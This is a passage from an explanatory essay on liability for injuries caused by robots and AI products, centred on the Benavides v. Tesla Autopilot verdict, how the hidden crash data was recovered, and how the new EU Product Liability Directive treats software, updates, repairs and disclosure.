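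Several parties can safely be allowed to stop a robot, as long as each stop leaves it in a safe position. A vendor might need to halt a faulty model everywhere, and a remote operator may notice smoke in an empty house. Restarting the robot needs stricter limits. An operator looking through NEO's cameras may not see a child behind its legs, so after an emergency stop, somebody in the room should have to check around the robot and then release it by hand.

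## Product liability: a Tesla crash record and the new EU directive

Someone injured by a robot may be able to claim compensation from its vendor, but much of the evidence will be inside the machine or on the vendor's servers. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida case about a car crash, depended partly on a recording that Tesla had told the victims did not exist.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot steering when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was seriously injured.

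### How the plaintiffs recovered the crash data

The car had saved a "collision snapshot", a package of video and sensor data from around the time of the crash. Within minutes it sent the snapshot to Tesla, received an acknowledgement and marked its own copy for deletion. Electrek (2025) reports that when Angulo and Benavides Leon's family later sued and asked for this data, Tesla told them there was none. Electrek also reports that a Tesla lawyer had told the police investigator how to word his request for evidence.

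The plaintiffs hired Alan Moore, a mechanical engineer who reconstructs accidents, to recover data from the Autopilot computer. They also approached a hacker called greentheonly, known online for extracting data from damaged Teslas. According to The Washington Post's account, quoted by FlowingData (2025), the hacker opened a copy of the computer's contents and within minutes found the data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it.

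The hacker used the data to make an annotated video of what he says Autopilot detected. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* describes the system plotting a path straight through Angulo's truck. The hacker did not testify, but the data became a key part of the plaintiffs' case. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data, and one of its lawyers called it "an amazingly helpful piece of information".

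The snapshot let the plaintiffs argue that Autopilot had detected the parked vehicle and failed to warn McGee, as Fortune (2025) reported during the trial. Without it, they could still show that he was not looking and that the car did not stop. They also argued that Tesla should have limited Autopilot to the major roads it had designed the system for. They showed the jury Tesla's written denials that it had the data, so the snapshot was evidence about the company's conduct as well as how the car performed.

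Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's speed control, and the manual tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times.

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It set compensatory damages at $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million going to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can say how much the snapshot affected the result.

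Other cases suggest that such records matter to both sides. In 2023 a California jury cleared Tesla over the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 had left a freeway and hit a tree. Fortune (2023) reports that Tesla had argued there was no evidence he had turned Autopilot on. In Texas, a Model 3 crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

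Neither Benavides Leon nor Angulo owned the Tesla, so an owner's right to inspect it would have belonged to McGee, whom the plaintiffs also blamed. The bystanders' case depended on a court's power to make Tesla disclose evidence and on a separate copy of the computer's memory, which showed that Tesla's answer was wrong. The public might never have heard about the data if the plaintiffs had settled. According to The Spokesman-Review, Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister told reporters that they had turned down a lot of money in a confidential settlement because they wanted people to know.

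### The appeal

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states, and several groups filed briefs supporting the company on 9 July. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

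The brief from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, could matter more for machine design. The Chamber objects to what it sees as a new duty to fit cars with features that are not standard in the industry. If the court agrees, vendors will have less reason to add a safeguard before their competitors do. The Chamber still listed the appeal as pending in August, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

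### What the EU directive covers

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. As first published, it covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old rules covered only those placed before that date. Neither would have covered a robot placed on the market on 9 December. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". Machines that vendors supplied before 9 December 2026 stay under the old rules, even if a shop sells them to a customer in 2027.

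Under both directives, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the vendor was careless. A guest or passer-by can claim as well as the owner. The new directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to other property and the loss of private data. It does not cover the defective product itself, so owners of Moxie robots could not have used it to get a refund. A breach of privacy alone is not enough for a claim, so people whose homes were visible through DJI's vacuums would have to rely on data protection law.

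Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the device or in the cloud. A digital service that a product needs for one of its functions counts as a component if the vendor controls the service. The recitals give the example of a voice assistant that operates other devices. They also exclude mere information, such as the content of an e-book, so it is unclear whether a talking toy's bad advice would count as a defect. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for separate AI liability rules in early 2025. That leaves this directive as the EU's main no-fault regime for harm from AI, according to the *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wolf Theiss.

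A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider whether the product can learn after its sale, how other devices may affect it, and whether it meets security requirements relevant to safety. A vendor that designs a machine able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Courts must also allow for foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration and children's behaviour. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A European court applying these rules to a crash like McGee's would probably give Tesla's manual little weight.

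The driver's share of the blame would also matter less under the directive. In Florida, Tesla owes only its third of the compensatory damages. Under the directive, a vendor would owe a bystander full compensation even if somebody else, such as the driver, was also at fault, and could then try to recover some of it from that person. However, the directive provides only for compensation, not for punitive damages like the $200 million in the Florida case.

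Vendors normally escape liability if they can show that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, a connected service or a lack of safety updates within their control. A vendor has control as long as it can send updates. The duty to supply updates comes from laws such as the Cyber Resilience Act, not from the directive. But under the directive, a vendor that could have sent a safety update and didn't may have to pay for any resulting injury. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reached the market, so this liability can outlast a five-year support period.

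### Disclosure and presumed defects

Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the vendor fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, for example by lacking a log that the law requires
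- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use

If the case is still too complex to prove, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its role in the injury, is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Vendors can rebut all of these presumptions.

These rules would have helped the Benavides family only partly. A court can hardly penalise a company for withholding evidence until someone shows that the evidence exists. In this case, showing that required a copy of the computer's memory and a person who could read it. If a robot stores its logs only on the vendor's servers, the injured person has no second copy to check. American courts can also punish a company for withholding evidence, but claimants have to persuade them to. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* describes a request for such a penalty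 by another family, which claims that Tesla repeatedly refused to hand over records of impact tests.

How well disclosure works in Europe will depend on national law. Denmark's draft law lets courts order a company to create new documents by organising the information it holds, which could make a robot's raw logs understandable to a judge. Finland's draft limits disclosure orders to existing evidence and rules out fines for disobeying them (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025, updated August 2026).

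### How many countries have passed the law

All 27 member states must have national laws in place by 9 December 2026, but Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished by September. Wolf Theiss adds Slovakia. Germany's Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The German rules take effect on 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

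Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland, Romania and Slovenia had not finished putting the new EU directive into national law by late November. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress by September.

If a country misses the deadline for adopting the directive, an injured person there may have to use the old national rules until the new law passes. Bulgaria's draft law would address this by applying retroactively to products placed on the market after 8 December. Slovenia's would cover only products placed on the market after it takes effect, so a robot sold there in the meantime might never come under the new rules.

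### Three injuries under the directive

Suppose a home robot's arm sometimes swings too far when sunlight dazzles its camera. The vendor sends an update that fixes this, the owner declines it, and the arm breaks the owner's wrist. The robot had the defect when it reached the market, so the vendor is liable in principle. But the court may reduce or refuse compensation if the owner's negligence contributed to the injury. The directive's recitals give failing to install an update as an example of such negligence. If the losses are €20,000 and the court finds the owner 40 per cent to blame, the owner gets €12,000.

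The directive has no formula for that split. An owner who ignored a clear warning about the arm should lose more compensation than one who refused an update because it also installed an unwanted assistant. The vendor has a stronger defence if the danger is a new method of attack and the vendor promptly offered a patch, because the recitals exclude liability when the owner chose not to install a security update. If the arm hits a guest, the owner's refusal doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the guest.

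In a second case, a repair shop replaces the robot's distance sensor, and a week later the robot knocks a guest over. An ordinary repair does not make the shop liable under the directive, so the answer depends on what went wrong:

- If the new sensor was defective, its manufacturer is liable. The robot's vendor is liable too if it supplied or authorised the part.
- If the shop fitted a good sensor badly, the vendor can argue that the defect arose later and outside its control. The guest would have to sue the shop for negligence under national law.
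- If the shop fitted a different kind of sensor that made the robot more dangerous, this may be a substantial modification. The shop then counts as a manufacturer if it goes on to supply the robot commercially. Selling the robot would count, but it is less certain that handing it back to its owner would.

The guest could also argue that the robot was defective from the start because it moved at full speed without checking its new sensor. Vendors can foresee that sensors will need replacing.

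Repairers have some reason to worry about being the easiest target for liability claims. Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, predicted in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that injured consumers would turn to the local business they had dealt with for compensation. It asked for the German law to state that a repair with original or demonstrably equivalent parts is not normally a substantial modification if the product stays safe and keeps its original purpose.

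If an owner installs independent firmware and the robot then steps on a guest's foot, the vendor avoids liability if it proves that the defect probably came from the new software, which the vendor neither supplied nor authorised. As under the Cyber Resilience Act, an owner who keeps the modified robot at home does not count as its manufacturer, and volunteers who wrote the firmware outside any business are exempt. The guest may therefore have no claim under the directive and would have to sue the owner for negligence.

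The vendor would still be liable if the cause was a defect in its own hardware, such as a failed brake. It might also ask the court to make an injured owner hand over evidence, since the duty to disclose applies to both sides. An owner who has changed the software should therefore keep a copy of what they installed.

### Altered products in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and many states let a manufacturer defend itself by showing that somebody altered the product after sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder without its guard, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the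 danger of removing a safety device. New Jersey is stricter, and under *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984) a manufacturer can be liable if it should have foreseen the alteration and a safer original design would have prevented the injury.

Some repair statutes, like Oregon's, also shield the vendor from liability for a repairer's mistakes, but not for defects in its own product. If a repaired robot drops a hot pan, the parties will disagree about whether the repair or a defect caused it, and the robot's logs may be the only way to find out.

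US bills have sought both to expand and to limit companies' liability. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. It does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse when Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems died in committee on 13 March 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting. Its sponsor could reintroduce it.

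### Liability as a reason to lock or open devices

A vendor that has to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. If one robot in 5,000 causes an injury that costs €500,000, the expected cost is €100 per robot, so an emergency stop that prevents most of those injuries is worth fitting at €50. Liability also gives vendors a reason to keep good logs, which can clear them, as the accelerator data did for Tesla in Texas. But logs can also be used as evidence against a vendor, and some vendors may decide to record no more than the law requires. That would be risky under the EU directive, because missing records could make the claimant's case so difficult to prove that the court presumes a defect.

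Vendors can also argue that liability forces them to lock their devices. They have to prove that a defect arose after the sale, and every robot with unfamiliar software could lead to an expensive dispute between experts. An unlocked device may be easier for intruders to attack, and a security weakness can itself be a defect. In a state like New Jersey, a safety feature that owners can easily remove might count against the design.

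The EU directive weakens this argument considerably. According to its recitals, a vendor does not consent to other people's software merely by making it technically possible to install, or by not prohibiting it. A vendor could therefore let owners unlock a robot without becoming liable for the software they install. A lock can even increase a vendor's liability, because a vendor that keeps sole control of updates remains liable for the robot's software. A log of every software change, which the owner could read but not alter, would solve most of the remaining problems of proof.

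A vendor might also try to reduce its liability by closing its update servers. Because control depends on the ability to send updates, the vendor could argue that its control had ended. It would still be liable for defects that existed before then, but perhaps not for dangers that emerged afterwards. Courts should be reluctant to accept this argument, since it would reward vendors for abandoning their customers, but the directive does not clearly rule it out.

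No study appears to have measured whether liability makes vendors lock their products or open them, and the EU directive is too new to provide evidence. The nearest evidence concerns owners' behaviour. A 1994 US law ended manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft once they were 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that aircraft became less likely to have an accident after passing that age, apparently because their owners and pilots took more care. People who bear the risk of a machine may well look after it better. But pilots are trained and usually on board, whereas a badly modified home robot may hurt a guest who had no say in the modification.
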